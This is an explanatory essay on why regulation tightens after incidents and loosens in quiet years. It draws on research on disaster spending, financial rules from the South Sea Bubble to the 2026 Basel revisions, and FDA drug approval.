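All these politicians want credit for being competent, whereas Weaver's want to escape blame. If politicians are seeking credit, the best-informed ones should overshoot most, and replacing ignorant colleagues with experts should reduce the overshooting. If they are avoiding blame, expertise should help only as far as it makes decisions easier to defend.

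The model depends on voters drawing a subtle conclusion from the strictness of bank rules, which most people do not keep track of, so it is more plausible for a few famous reforms than for routine regulation. It also covers a single election and takes the public mood as given, so rules swing only because the mood does. Almasi and colleagues suggest that their model might explain why booms and busts in the Nordic countries, which have little corruption, did not bring excessive loosening or tightening, but a handful of similar countries is a weak test.

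### Do voters reward prevention?

Natural disasters provide the best-known evidence on what voters reward. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra compared federal spending with the results of five presidential elections across more than 3,000 US counties, controlling for lasting differences between counties and for national trends. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief, mostly payments to victims after a disaster. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection or planning for earthquakes, brought no measurable gain.

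This is a poor incentive. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. These are averages, and additional spending would probably have prevented less per dollar. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief but only $195 million a year on preparedness.

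Criticism after disasters may have widened the gap between US spending on relief and on preparedness, drawing money away from prevention. Officials at the disaster agency FEMA told Healy and Malhotra that the growing emphasis on relief came partly from the reaction to the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew, when critics focused on failures to help victims. For every dollar of relief, the government spent 28 cents on preparedness in the three years before the 1988 election and 5 cents in the three years before the 2004 election.

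These results help explain why protection erodes in quiet years, but they are less useful for explaining why rules tighten after an incident. Relief spending rose with the damage in a county, while preparedness spending showed no significant response. Unlike a flood wall, a new safety rule is both prevention and a visible reaction to the incident, so voters who would ignore the wall may reward the rule.

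*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) challenges the idea that voters prefer disaster relief to prevention. It reports surveys of 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention increased a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

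People may not vote the way they answer surveys. To check, Gilens and colleagues collected state ballot measures on disaster preparedness from 1990 to 2022. Voters passed nine of the 11 that legislatures had put on general election ballots, or 82%, compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures put on those ballots over a similar period. Eleven is a small number, and some of these votes came soon after a disaster, when support would have been unusually high. The survey respondents were also not a random sample.

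The two studies may both be right, since the public could value prevention and still fail to reward it. Gilens and colleagues told people what each governor had spent, whereas the voters in Healy and Malhotra's data had to find out for themselves. Relief follows an event that everyone has heard about, but few people ever learn that a culvert has been widened.

Politicians may also misread the public. According to the 2035 Initiative's policy brief *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically think voters care more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one. Legislators who believe this have little reason to publicise prevention, so voters hear even less about it.

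Better information might not be enough. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) models voters who are fully rational and know that their politicians spend too little on prevention, yet re-elect them at very high rates. These voters cannot see politicians' motives, so they cannot tell whether a politician who proposes an expensive dam wants to protect the town or reward a contractor. If this is a large part of the problem, publicity for prevention would have to include evidence that the money was well spent.

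### Rules that arrive late

Rules also take time to write, and their effects take time to measure. Let *x*(*t*) be the amount by which a rule is too strict in year *t*, with negative values meaning that it is too lax. Each year the regulator removes a fraction *k* of the error, but works from information that is *T* years old:

*x*′(*t*) = −*k* · *x*(*t* − *T*)

Here *x*′(*t*) is the speed at which the rule is changing. Whether the rule settles down depends only on the product *kT*.

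| *kT* | What happens to the rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 1/e, about 0.37 | It moves to the right level without overshooting |
| Between 0.37 and π/2, about 1.57 | It overshoots in both directions, by less each time |
| Exactly π/2 | It can swing for ever by the same amount |
| Above π/2 | It swings ever more widely |

*Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (2020) states these ranges for the case where *k* is 1. Wang (2014), in *On the Instability and Critical Damping Conditions*, showed that elementary mathematics is enough to derive the two boundaries. One way begins by trying a solution of the form *x*(*t*) = e^(*st*), which works if

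*s* = −*k* · e^(−*sT*)

A rule settles without swinging only if *s* is a negative real number. Substituting *s* = −*y*/*T* gives the condition *kT* = *y* · e^(−*y*). The right-hand side has a maximum of 1/e, at *y* = 1, so the rule must swing if *kT* is greater than 1/e.

At the upper boundary the swings neither shrink nor grow, so *s* is purely imaginary, *s* = *ib*. The real and imaginary parts give cos(*bT*) = 0 and *b* = *k* · sin(*bT*). The smallest solution is *bT* = π/2 with *b* = *k*, so *kT* = π/2. Each full swing then lasts 2π/*b*, or four times the delay. *Delayed control driven oscillations in plant roots* (2026) reaches the same result for a very different system.

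Suppose the regulator corrects errors at a rate of 0.5 a year with a delay of two years, so that *kT* is 1. A rule has been ten points too strict for some time when the regulator begins to loosen it. For the first two years, the regulator sees an error of ten points, so it loosens the rule by five points a year. By the end of year two the rule is exactly right. But the regulator is still responding to old errors, so it keeps loosening until the end of year four, when the rule is five points too lax. The rule is right again late in year seven, and about 2.4 points too strict late in year nine. Each swing is a little less than half the size of the last, and a full cycle takes about 9.4 years.

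The numbers in this illustration are invented, but delays of this length are realistic. The US Dodd-Frank Act, which followed the 2008 financial crisis, required 243 sets of detailed rules, and Almasi and colleagues report that agencies needed about four years to complete nearly all of them.

In the example, the regulator could avoid overshooting by correcting the rule more slowly, at no more than about 0.18 a year, or by cutting the delay to less than nine months. A company that sees the effect of a change to its safety classifier within two weeks could correct nearly all of an error in a few months without overshooting. An agency that tried to move as fast using two-year-old information would make its swings worse.

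The model also assumes that regulators ignore changes already under way. A regulator who tracked those changes could stop loosening before the rule became too lax. Swings die out when *kT* is below 1.57, so in that case delay alone would not keep the rule moving for decades, and new incidents would have to restart the swings.

### Telling blame from learning

All these explanations predict that rules will tighten after incidents and loosen in quiet years, so the pattern alone is not evidence that officials are avoiding blame. A better test is whether the size of the response tracks more closely how much the incident revealed or how much publicity it received.

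In one hypothetical lift failure, inspectors discover a type of crack that nobody knew could form, and only a trade magazine covers it. In another, a cable wears out at the rate engineers predicted, but a passenger films it and millions of people watch the clip. A regulator that wants to learn from failures should tighten the rules after the first and do little after the second. If it does the opposite, learning cannot be its main motive.

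To apply this test, researchers need to estimate how much an incident should have taught regulators, which they can calculate where records are long. A regulator that has recorded ten accidents in 100 years should raise its estimate of the accident rate by about 9% after another one, and a much larger response needs a separate justification, such as a newly discovered fault. The test is weakest for new technologies, where a single accident can justify a rise of 80% and a strong reaction is consistent with either motive.

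Some evidence suggests that publicity matters. Healy and Malhotra cite Besley and Burgess (2002), who found that politicians in India respond more aggressively to crises where the media are more active. However, this research concerned help for people in a crisis, not the strictness of rules. Newspapers also inform officials, so politicians in places with more newspapers may simply know more about what has gone wrong.

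Publicity and information usually arrive together, because serious failures attract more reporters, so their effects are hard to separate. Researchers can partly solve this problem by studying incidents whose coverage depended on luck. A factory fire on the day of a national election will get less attention than a similar fire a week later, though investigators can learn just as much from it.

Even a clear link between publicity and regulation would not prove that officials feared for their careers. The voters in Aizenman's model might demand more protection after reading about a crisis, and the politicians in *Regulatory Cycles* follow the public mood in order to look competent. To isolate the effect of blame avoidance, researchers also need comparisons like Leaver's between utility commissioners on long and short terms.

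The same test works for loosening. Regulators who are learning from evidence relax a rule as inspections, test results and accident-free years accumulate. If regulators relax it when the press loses interest, before any new evidence arrives, learning is an unlikely explanation.

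## Financial rules through booms and crises

Finance has the longest record for testing these explanations, because a few countries have been through several booms and crashes in three centuries. The economist Jihad Dagher, who also worked on the model of politicians exaggerating to look competent, compared ten such episodes in *Revisiting the Political Economy of Financial Crises* (2018). Dagher found that in nearly all of them governments relaxed rules or supervision as the boom grew and tightened them after the crash.

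### Ten famous crashes

Dagher started from the economists Charles Kindleberger and Robert Aliber's list of the ten greatest financial bubbles and split their entry for the 2000s into separate crises in the United States, Ireland and Spain. Dagher then removed three early or unsuitable cases, including the Dutch tulip mania, and added the London crash of 1825. The other six cases are the South Sea Bubble of 1720, the Wall Street crash of 1929, the Japanese, Swedish and South Korean crises of the 1990s, and the American dot-com bust.

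Dagher called a policy pro-cyclical if it helped credit and asset prices grow during a boom or restricted credit during a bust. This includes tax breaks for house buyers and lax supervision, as well as changes in the rules themselves. The definition does not depend on whether a policy did more good than harm, so the study can show that rules swung but not that they went too far.

The oldest case is the Bubble Act, which barred new joint-stock companies without official approval. Parliament passed it in June 1720, two months before the South Sea Company's collapse began, though many accounts treat it as an angry response to the crash. The company had pressed for the Act to hold back rivals who were competing for investors' money. Parliament responded to the crash by keeping the Act for a century. It repealed the Act in June 1825, during the next boom, when many members had stakes in new companies,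 and a panic followed that autumn.

The public blamed the Bank of England for the panic of 1825, so Parliament loosened some banking rules in 1826. It ended part of the Bank's monopoly and allowed banks with many shareholders to open more than 65 miles from London. Lawmakers expected bigger banks with more capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses first) to survive runs. Measuring this response by counting restrictions would therefore give the wrong direction.

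Sweden fits the pattern least well. It lifted old banking restrictions before its crisis, but supervision did not weaken, and the overhaul afterwards was milder. Dagher suggests that low corruption protected its institutions. Dagher notes that an unsustainable exchange rate caused much of the crisis, which would have given Sweden less reason to rewrite its bank rules.

Figures on regulatory strictness are scarce and can mislead. Staffing at US financial regulators jumped around 1990, fell back to its mid-1980s level by the height of the housing boom, and rose again after 2008. Much of the jump around 1990 came from winding up failed savings banks, so these swings may not reflect a cycle in strictness. In Ireland, the central bank's staff costs rose throughout the boom while the government openly promoted "light-touch" regulation.

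The study's choice of famous crashes is a more serious limit. All ten booms ended badly, so they cannot show how often governments loosen rules in booms that end quietly. If governments loosen rules in nine booms out of ten whether or not a crash follows, then loosening before nine crashes out of ten would not be evidence that it causes them. Famous crashes are also the ones most likely to provoke a response. The study is better evidence that financial rules usually tighten after a severe crash, and that some of the tightening later disappears.

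Dagher's evidence includes World Bank surveys from 2001 to 2011, which show that countries where a banking crisis had cost the government more also tightened their bank rules more. Dagher took this as a sign that public frustration influenced the response. But a costlier crisis may also reveal more weaknesses in the rules, so regulators could have tightened them more simply because they had learned more.

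Voters voted out the governing party after nearly all ten crises. Herbert Hoover won 40 of the 48 American states in 1928 and only six in 1932. Politicians have good reason to fear being in office during a crash, but this fear does not easily explain the tightening. The new government usually wrote the stricter rules, and few people blamed it for the crisis. Barack Obama, who signed the main US law after 2008, had campaigned against the excesses of Wall Street and could claim credit for acting on them. Fear of being blamed for a second crash may also have contributed.

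### An American cycle, 2002 to 2026

| Date | Event | Effect on the rules in force |
|---|---|---|
| July 2002 | The Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes auditors report on companies' internal controls | Tighter |
| July 2010 | The Dodd-Frank Act sets stricter standards for banks with at least $50 billion in assets | Tighter |
| May 2018 | Congress raises that threshold to $250 billion, in stages | Looser |
| March 2023 | Silicon Valley Bank fails with about $209 billion in assets | None |
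| July 2023 | Regulators propose raising capital requirements for large banks by an estimated 16% | None |
| 2024 | The Federal Reserve plans a milder version, with a 9% rise for the very largest banks | None |
| March 2026 | Regulators withdraw the 2023 proposal and issue three new ones | None until they are final |
| September 2026 | The Federal Reserve decides to average stress test results over two years | Smaller yearly changes |

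The Sarbanes-Oxley Act followed accounting scandals at large companies such as Enron and WorldCom. Fear of blame is a plausible motive, because the politicians who passed the law were already in office when the scandals broke and faced congressional elections about three months after passing it. The law's most disputed provision, section 404(b), required auditors to report on companies' controls against error and fraud. A 2004 regulatory standard turned this into a full audit, which was very expensive for smaller companies.

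Banks above Dodd-Frank's $50 billion threshold faced higher capital requirements and stress tests, which estimate how much a bank would lose in a severe recession. Congress left most of the detail to agencies. Dagher cites the law firm Davis Polk's count of 390 required rules, a broader tally than the 243 used by Almasi and colleagues. By the end of 2015, the agencies had finished 267 of the 390 and had not yet proposed 83.

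By then Congress was already reconsidering some post-crisis rules. In 2018 it freed around two dozen banks from the strictest regime, according to *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018). The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, could still apply the stricter standards to individual banks with more than $100 billion in assets. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, thought the old size threshold had probably been too low and the new one might be too high. He gave the example of Countrywide, the country's largest subprime mortgage lender before the 2008 crisis, which would have fallen between the two.

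Growth alone justified some of the rise in the threshold. Even if nobody decides to tighten it, a fixed dollar threshold gets stricter each year as inflation and growth carry more banks across it. The US economy grew by about 37% in dollar terms between 2010 and 2018, so a threshold that kept pace would have risen from $50 billion to roughly $69 billion. The other $181 billion of the increase loosened the rule.

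Silicon Valley Bank was in the size range for which Congress had eased the rules. It took deposits mainly from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term, government-backed bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling some of them. Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

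The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, blamed the bank's managers, slow supervisors and the loosened rules. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have had to hold enough easily sold assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals, and the review estimated that it would have been about 9% short in December 2022. That shortfall might have forced the bank to act sooner. Stress tests might not have helped, since their scenarios in those years assumed a recession with falling interest rates. Michael Barr, who led the review, had joined the Federal Reserve after the rules were loosened and so had little to lose by criticising that decision, but the review also criticised the Federal Reserve's own staff.

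Regulators then moved to tighten the rules, but the changes never got past the proposal stage. They had been working for years on capital rules to carry out an international agreement, Basel III, and the July 2023 version covered banks with at least $100 billion in assets. The estimated increases in capital requirements, 16% and then 9%, come from EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). They don't show exactly how far the plan shrank, because the first covers all affected bank holding companies and the second only the largest banks. R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026), a commentary by a think tank that favours the change, reports that the Federal Reserve and two other agencies dropped the 2023 plan in March 2026.

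The new version may leave banks with lower capital requirements than they have now. The Chinese business news service 第一财经 (Yicai, 2026) reported that it could free billions of dollars for lending, share buybacks and dividends. According to *Bowman: Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules* (Schroeder, 2026), Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that she expected a final vote by the end of the year. If the vote goes as she expects, rules that regulators proposed in 2023 to raise requirements will probably lower them.

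The other change of 2026 looks more like a correction. Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reports that the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to average each bank's stress test results over two years and to seek public comment on its scenarios and models every year. If part of each result is random error, independent from year to year, averaging halves the typical year-to-year change that the error causes. The drawback is that when a bank becomes much riskier, only half of the resulting increase in its requirement takes effect in the first year.

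The Federal Reserve is also drafting a rule to update its dollar thresholds every five years. *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman* (Bautzer, 2026) reported in June that banks had hoped for automatic adjustment. Indexing the thresholds would stop growth from tightening the rules unnoticed and remove one of the arguments for a large one-off loosening like that of 2018.

### Do reforms erode, or do mistakes stick?

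*The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee, 2012) describes a "Regulatory Sine Curve", in which financial regulation tightens after a crisis and loosens as public anger fades. Coffee starts from the economist Mancur Olson's argument that small, well-funded groups usually beat large, scattered ones. A bank that could lose millions from a rule will hire lobbyists, while an investor who would gain a few dollars has little reason to follow the issue. A crisis briefly changes this, because politicians can win support by organising the angry public. Once the anger fades, the industry regains its advantage. Agencies then write weak rules and enforce them half-heartedly, and Congress eventually repeals some of them.

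Rules on systemic risk, the danger that one bank's failure brings down others, are especially vulnerable to being weakened. Investors' usual representatives, such as pension funds and unions, may side with the banks because stricter rules can reduce lending and employment.

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, thinks the main failure is in the laws themselves. Romano (2014) argues in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* that legislators cannot wait until they understand a crisis, because voters and the press demand action. They therefore adopt proposals that advocates had prepared for other problems. Romano's main example is Sarbanes-Oxley, whose requirements for independent audit committees and limits on auditors' other services had little support in academic research. Romano's later postscript, *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*,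 describes the result as a one-way ratchet in which each crisis adds rules that Congress can rarely remove.

Romano also argues that Congress passed so much work to agencies because legislators get credit for acting and can blame the agency if the rules fail. This explanation draws on the political scientist Morris Fiorina and resembles Hood's agency strategies. Delegation might also be a sensible way to gather information before deciding, but Romano finds this less convincing because agencies had already missed 104 of Dodd-Frank's deadlines within a year, and no one could have expected careful study on that timetable. Romano's argument is based on incentives, without direct evidence of what legislators were thinking.

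Coffee and Romano draw opposite lessons from the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated ordinary banking from issuing and trading securities until Congress repealed the separation in 1999. Coffee counts the law's long life as a success for reform, while Romano sees a mistake that took decades to correct even after most experts agreed on its flaws. Dagher points out that the United States had no financial crisis between the Depression-era reforms and the mid-1980s. This gives Coffee some support, although many other rules and conditions also changed over those fifty years.

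Coffee and Romano disagree about Section 404(b) in the same way. Coffee says regulators and Congress cut it back quickly, while Romano says Congress took eight years to exempt only the smallest companies. Both descriptions are accurate. The delay hardly hurt the smallest companies, because the securities regulator kept postponing their obligation until Congress removed it. Slightly larger companies had to pay for the required audits in the meantime, though a relaxed standard later made the audits cheaper.

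Coffee's account best explains what happened to bankers' pay. Many observers thought that bonuses had encouraged reckless lending, and Citigroup paid $5.33 billion in bonuses for 2008, a year in which it lost $27.7 billion. Dodd-Frank required regulators to restrict such incentives. They published draft rules in 2011 and revised them in 2016. The 2016 version would have made top executives at the biggest banks wait four years for 60% of their incentive pay, but neither version took effect. Romano's ratchet cannot explain why regulators never adopted the rules, and a hasty, badly drafted law would have been a reason to write different rules on pay rather than adopt none.

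Romano better explains why the post-2008 rules missed Silicon Valley Bank. Bad mortgage loans caused the 2008 crisis, so the new rules focused on the risk that borrowers would not repay. Silicon Valley Bank held bonds that were almost certain to be repaid but lost value when interest rates rose. Romano had warned that crisis laws target the last problem, and that regulators do no better than Congress at avoiding this. An earlier Basel agreement had relied on banks' own estimates of their risks, which proved badly wrong in 2008.

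Romano would like Congress to wait until it understands a crisis before acting, or else to include expiry dates and room for experiments in its laws. Coffee accepts that rushed laws contain errors, but expects that Congress would pass almost nothing if it waited until the public had calmed down. The history of the pay rules suggests that Coffee is right for obscure subjects that threaten banks' profits. Some rushed provisions may still not be worth keeping, and neither scholar has measured how many turned out to be useful.

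### Why some places swing less

Coffee's theory predicts that the swing should depend on political institutions. After 2008, the European Union acted more slowly than the United States and did less, and by 2018 it had undone far less. Coffee's explanation is that a single party can control the American presidency and Congress at once, so lobbyists need to win over only one leadership. No party governs all of Europe, and lobbyists who persuade the French president or the German chancellor still have to persuade the other member states.

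The two cases differ in many other ways. European banks, for example, supply a larger share of the credit in their economies, which might have made governments more cautious from the start. Since 2018, the EU has twice postponed its version of the Basel rules on banks' trading risks, partly because the United States had not adopted its own. Slower institutions may reduce a country's own regulatory swings but still leave it under pressure to match a rival's.

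Swings also differ between industries in the same country. Coffee argued that after Bernie Madoff's investment fraud was exposed in 2008, nobody could have campaigned to repeal the rules for mutual funds, while banks could campaign for a higher threshold and looser limits on trading. Savers understand what it means for a fund manager to steal their money, but few have an opinion on whether the threshold should be $50 billion or $250 billion. If Coffee is right, American rules for asset managers should swing less than those for banks, at least where the rules guard against theft.

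Dagher's figures on staff and budgets fit the idea that regulatory responses target the source of a crisis. The securities regulator's budget stayed flat during the dot-com boom and grew quickly after the crash, which left banks largely unharmed. A regulator learning from the crash would also concentrate on the industry that had failed, so this does not show that publicity caused the difference.

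### Rules before elections

Elections offer a cleaner test than crises because most take place on dates fixed long in advance. *Electoral cycles in macroprudential regulation* (Müller 2019) used 221 elections in 58 democracies from 2000 to 2014 to study macroprudential rules, which aim to protect the financial system as a whole. Examples include limits on the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the house, and extra capital requirements for banks that lend heavily to home buyers. The study is a working paper for the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system.

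The main measure is an index of changes in the capital that banks must hold against particular kinds of loan, mostly mortgages and consumer credit. It goes up when a country tightens these requirements and down when it loosens them. The index rose by 0.011 in an average quarter. In the quarter before an election, the change was 0.020 lower than in other quarters, and 0.041 lower when Müller compared quarters within the same country and year. This was mostly because regulators did not tighten the requirements, rather than because they loosened them.

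Elections explain only a small part of why countries change these rules. Pre-election quarters make up about 6% of the sample, so a difference of 0.020 in the index would account for less than 0.1% of its variance. Müller says the electoral cycle explains about 11% of the variation in these decisions, but that figure is the effect divided by the index's standard deviation (0.182), which does not measure a share of variation.

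The result also depends on a small sample of 51 changes in these capital requirements. No tightening fell in the quarter before an election, but even if all 51 changes had been tightenings, chance would have put only about three of them there. Müller tested whether the result was due to chance by making up 1,000 sets of election dates, and fewer than 1% of them produced a result as strong as the real dates did. Two other databases show a similar pattern, though the three sources often disagree about when a country changed its rules.

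The details fit the idea that governments want to please voters. The pre-election effect was −0.053 before close elections and −0.005 before the others. It was more than twice its usual size during credit booms, when these rules are supposed to get stricter. Müller found no clear sign that regulators caught up afterwards, although the evidence on this is weaker. Germany's parliament blocked limits on household borrowing relative to income eight weeks before the 2017 election. The US easing for mid-sized banks also came six months before an election, but it concerned rules that most voters would never notice, so it may not fit the same pattern.

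Central bank independence made no clear difference to the cycle in macroprudential rules, even where the central bank was in charge of them. In the same countries, interest rates tended to be lower before elections where the central bank was dependent on the government, but not where it was highly independent. One explanation for the difference is that a cap on mortgages has obvious losers, who will complain to their representatives, while a change in interest rates affects everyone. A government can also undo the effect of a cap by cutting taxes on house purchases.

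The cycle disappeared where a financial stability committee had the power to put rules into effect, but not where the committee could only give advice. These committees bring together several agencies and sometimes the finance ministry. However, the countries that gave committees this power may have been less inclined to interfere anyway.

### What blame explains and what lobbying explains

Müller found no sign that banks were behind the cycle, which was no stronger where a few banks dominated the market, campaign finance rules were weak, former politicians sat on bank boards, or the central bank's governor had worked in finance. These are crude measures of influence, but together with the results for close elections, the findings suggest that politicians were worried about borrowers.

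Blame can therefore push rules in both directions. After a crash, people blame politicians for having allowed too much, which helps explain why laws come so quickly and why Congress leaves the difficult choices to agencies. During a boom, the only people with a visible grievance are those whom a new rule would stop from buying a house, and nobody can point to the crisis it would have prevented. A politician who fears blame will then put off tightening the rules, much as Leaver's less able commissioners put off rate reviews when only the companies were likely to complain.

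Lobbying explains more about rules that affect banks directly and that voters do not track, such as those on pay, trading and supervisory thresholds. Early in 2026, the American Bankers Association, the Financial Services Forum and 14 other business groups asked for changes to capital rules and stress tests (ABA Banking Journal). In December 2025, nearly all Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee had urged regulators not to restrict credit unnecessarily (*Committee Republicans Call for Balanced Approach to Basel III Endgame Capital Rules*, 2025). Regulators then moved in the direction that the business groups and the Republicans wanted.

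But the sequence does not prove that the requests caused the change. The regulators who withdrew the 2023 proposal were appointed by a different president from those who wrote it, and they might have withdrawn it without hearing from any banks. The public may also have lost interest because calm years made a crisis seem less likely, as in Aizenman's model. Dagher notes that support for financial regulation in US polls began to fall soon after 2012, as the economy recovered.

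The pay rules are the best evidence that lobbying mattered. Agencies failed to adopt them in the first six years, under Obama, whose party had written the law, so a change of government cannot explain that delay. Coffee blames the banks, which argued during the drafting that traders would leave for unregulated hedge funds. That risk could also have been a good reason for regulators to hesitate, and many traders did leave.

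## Drug approval between unsafe approvals and slow ones

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules on one drug at a time, so its errors are easier to trace than a bank regulator's. No company may sell a prescription drug in the United States until the FDA has found it safe and effective. Since the 1960s critics have attacked the agency both for approving harmful drugs and for holding back good ones.

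### A disaster that happened elsewhere

Thalidomide was a sleeping pill that caused birth defects when women took it during pregnancy. The FDA estimates that it harmed more than 10,000 children in 46 countries. The United States had not approved it, because Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept asking the company for better evidence. In *Celebrating a Public Health Milestone*, Hamburg, a later FDA commissioner, credits Kelsey's vigilance with sparing the country. Newspapers reported Kelsey's role in July 1962, and on 10 October President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments.

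Congress therefore changed a system that had just made the right decision on thalidomide. According to the FDA's summary, the amendments required drugs to be proven effective as well as safe, and tightened control of clinical trials and manufacturing. The effectiveness requirement would not have kept thalidomide out, since the pill did help people sleep. The controls on trials were more relevant, because thalidomide's American distributor had given samples to doctors while its application was pending. Congress was already considering a drug bill, and the publicity gave it new momentum, much as Romano describes for financial laws.

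The FDA's approvals of innovative drugs then fell from about 50 a year in the late 1950s to about 17 a year from 1965 to 1970. Congress had intended some of this drop, because it wanted to stop drugs that did not work. To find out whether good drugs were missing too, the researchers William Wardell and Louis Lasagna compared the United States with Britain. Time's *The Drug Lag* reported that of 180 new drugs introduced in the two countries in the decade from 1962, only 21 came out first in the United States alone.

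Beta blockers, which reduce the danger to people who have had a heart attack, became the best-known example of slow approval. According to Econlib, they arrived in Europe in 1967 but not in the United States until 1976, mainly because the FDA feared that long-term use might cause tumours. The concern was worth checking, and the agency ordered long animal studies, but the delay left American heart patients without the drugs' protection.

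No one noticed the drug lag for a decade, until someone compared two countries. *Drug Makers Say FDA Slowing New-Medicine Pipeline*, a 2008 press report in the Cayman Compass, says that Congress held hearings and that the FDA later approved several classes of heart drugs.

### Why a careful agency waits

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has the best-developed theory of the FDA's caution. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) models an agency that wants to keep its reputation for protecting consumers. That reputation helps it win public support, gain wider powers from Congress, and recruit and keep good staff. Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide, for example, helped the FDA gain broader discretion in 1962. An agency can therefore earn lasting credit for blocking a product, as well as escape blame.

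In the model, the agency watches trial results arrive and has to decide when to stop watching. The harm it has observed by time *t* is

*X*(*t*) = *μt* + *σz*(*t*)

where *μ* is the drug's true danger, *z*(*t*) is random noise and *σ* is the size of that noise. The agency's best estimate of the danger is *X*(*t*)/*t*, which has a variance of *σ*²/*t*. Waiting from the first month to the second halves the variance, but waiting from the twentieth to the twenty-first reduces it by only 5%. Because an approval is hard to take back, the agency approves only when the gain exceeds both the expected damage to its reputation and the value of learning more.

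An invented example shows how this differs from a simple cost-benefit calculation. Suppose the agency thinks there is a 20% chance that a drug is dangerous. Approving a safe drug raises its reputation by 30 points, and approving a dangerous one lowers it by 100. Approving now is worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 = 4 points on average. But if another year of trials would settle the question, and complaints about the delay would lower the agency's reputation by only 5 points, waiting is worth 0.8 × 30 − 5 = 19 points, so the agency waits. If patients organise and raise the loss from delay to 25 points, waiting is worth −1 and the agency approves at once. An agency that cared only about patients would sometimes wait as well, so slowness alone does not show that an agency is acting out of fear.

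Carpenter's model also predicts that large companies will get faster approvals, because the agency knows them better. It predicts that the first drug for a disease will be approved faster than later, better ones, because organised patients press hardest when they have no other treatment. Carpenter's main point is that these results could also arise if big companies had captured the agency, so they are not enough to tell the two theories apart. This also limits how far they support Carpenter's own theory.

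The cancer drug Avastin illustrates the assumption that approvals are hard to reverse. In February 2008 the FDA gave it early approval as a treatment for breast cancer, and later proposed to withdraw that approval. *Reputation and Precedent in the Bevacizumab Decision*, by Carpenter, Kesselheim and Joffe, describes the objections of the drug's maker, Genentech, which argued that the move had no precedent, that some groups of patients might still benefit and that patients should be free to choose. The FDA did not finish withdrawing the approval until November 2011.

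### Patients who knew what they were missing

Before the 1980s, patients had almost no part in drug approval. AIDS changed this because people with the disease were dying quickly, knew which drugs companies were testing, and organised to demand them. A speaker quoted in *Unhealthy Pharmaceutical Regulation* described FDA staff as so concentrated on safety that they "didn't realize they were protecting people to death". Edgar and Rothman (1990) argued in *New Rules for New Drugs* that the epidemic was reversing public attitudes and creating a "willingness to try any drug with the whisper of a chance".

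The FDA responded by speeding up its reviews for serious diseases. In the 1990s it began to grant accelerated approval based on early signs, such as a shrinking tumour, instead of proof that patients live longer.

Some activists soon worried that they had made approval too easy. Treatment Action Group (1995), an organisation of AIDS activists, complained that officials seemed to favour approving a drug unless data suggested it was unsafe. For the HIV drug ddC, the question had become whether further studies were possible or whether the FDA should "just approve it now". Once patients could get a drug from their doctor, many would not join a trial that might give them a placebo. Approving a drug too early could therefore prevent anyone from finding out whether it worked.

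The FDA's approval of eteplirsen in 2016 shows how strong the pressure to approve a drug can be. The drug treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease that destroys the muscles. Its maker, Sarepta, had tested it on twelve patients. More than a thousand patients and supporters came to the public hearing. The FDA's advisers voted against approval and its own reviewers agreed with them, but the agency approved the drug five months later.

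Patient groups can therefore correct an agency's tendency to fear blame for unsafe approvals more than blame for slow ones, or push it too far the other way. They represent some patients better than others. People with a fatal disease and no treatment have strong reason to organise, while people with mild high blood pressure will hardly notice that a slightly better pill is two years late. No one can organise the future patients who will unknowingly take a useless drug. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, an article critical of the agency, treats AIDS as a rare case in which patients organised against delay, and argues that even then officials could say they were only doing their job. The eteplirsen decision suggests that this defence has become less reliable.

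### Deadlines and what they cost

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 gave every drug company some of the leverage that AIDS patients had won. Companies pay fees that fund FDA reviewers, and the agency aims to finish 90% of reviews on time. If it misses the target, it may lose the money. It has six months to review priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatments. It had 12 months for other drugs until Congress cut this to 10 in 1997. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) note in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that anyone can see a missed deadline, whereas the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear.

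More money can speed up reviews without making them less careful. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) examined 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 extra staff. The amount of money the FDA had seemed to matter much more than whether it came from industry.

Still, drugs approved after the 1992 law have had more safety problems. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) counted drugs that later left the market for safety reasons or received a new black-box warning, the FDA's strongest. Over up to sixteen years of follow-up, the rate was 26.7 per 100 drugs approved after the law and 21.2 per 100 approved before it. The comparison could not establish that the law caused the difference. Part of the increase may reflect a greater readiness to issue warnings, since the FDA issued about twice as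 many in 2007 as in 2004.

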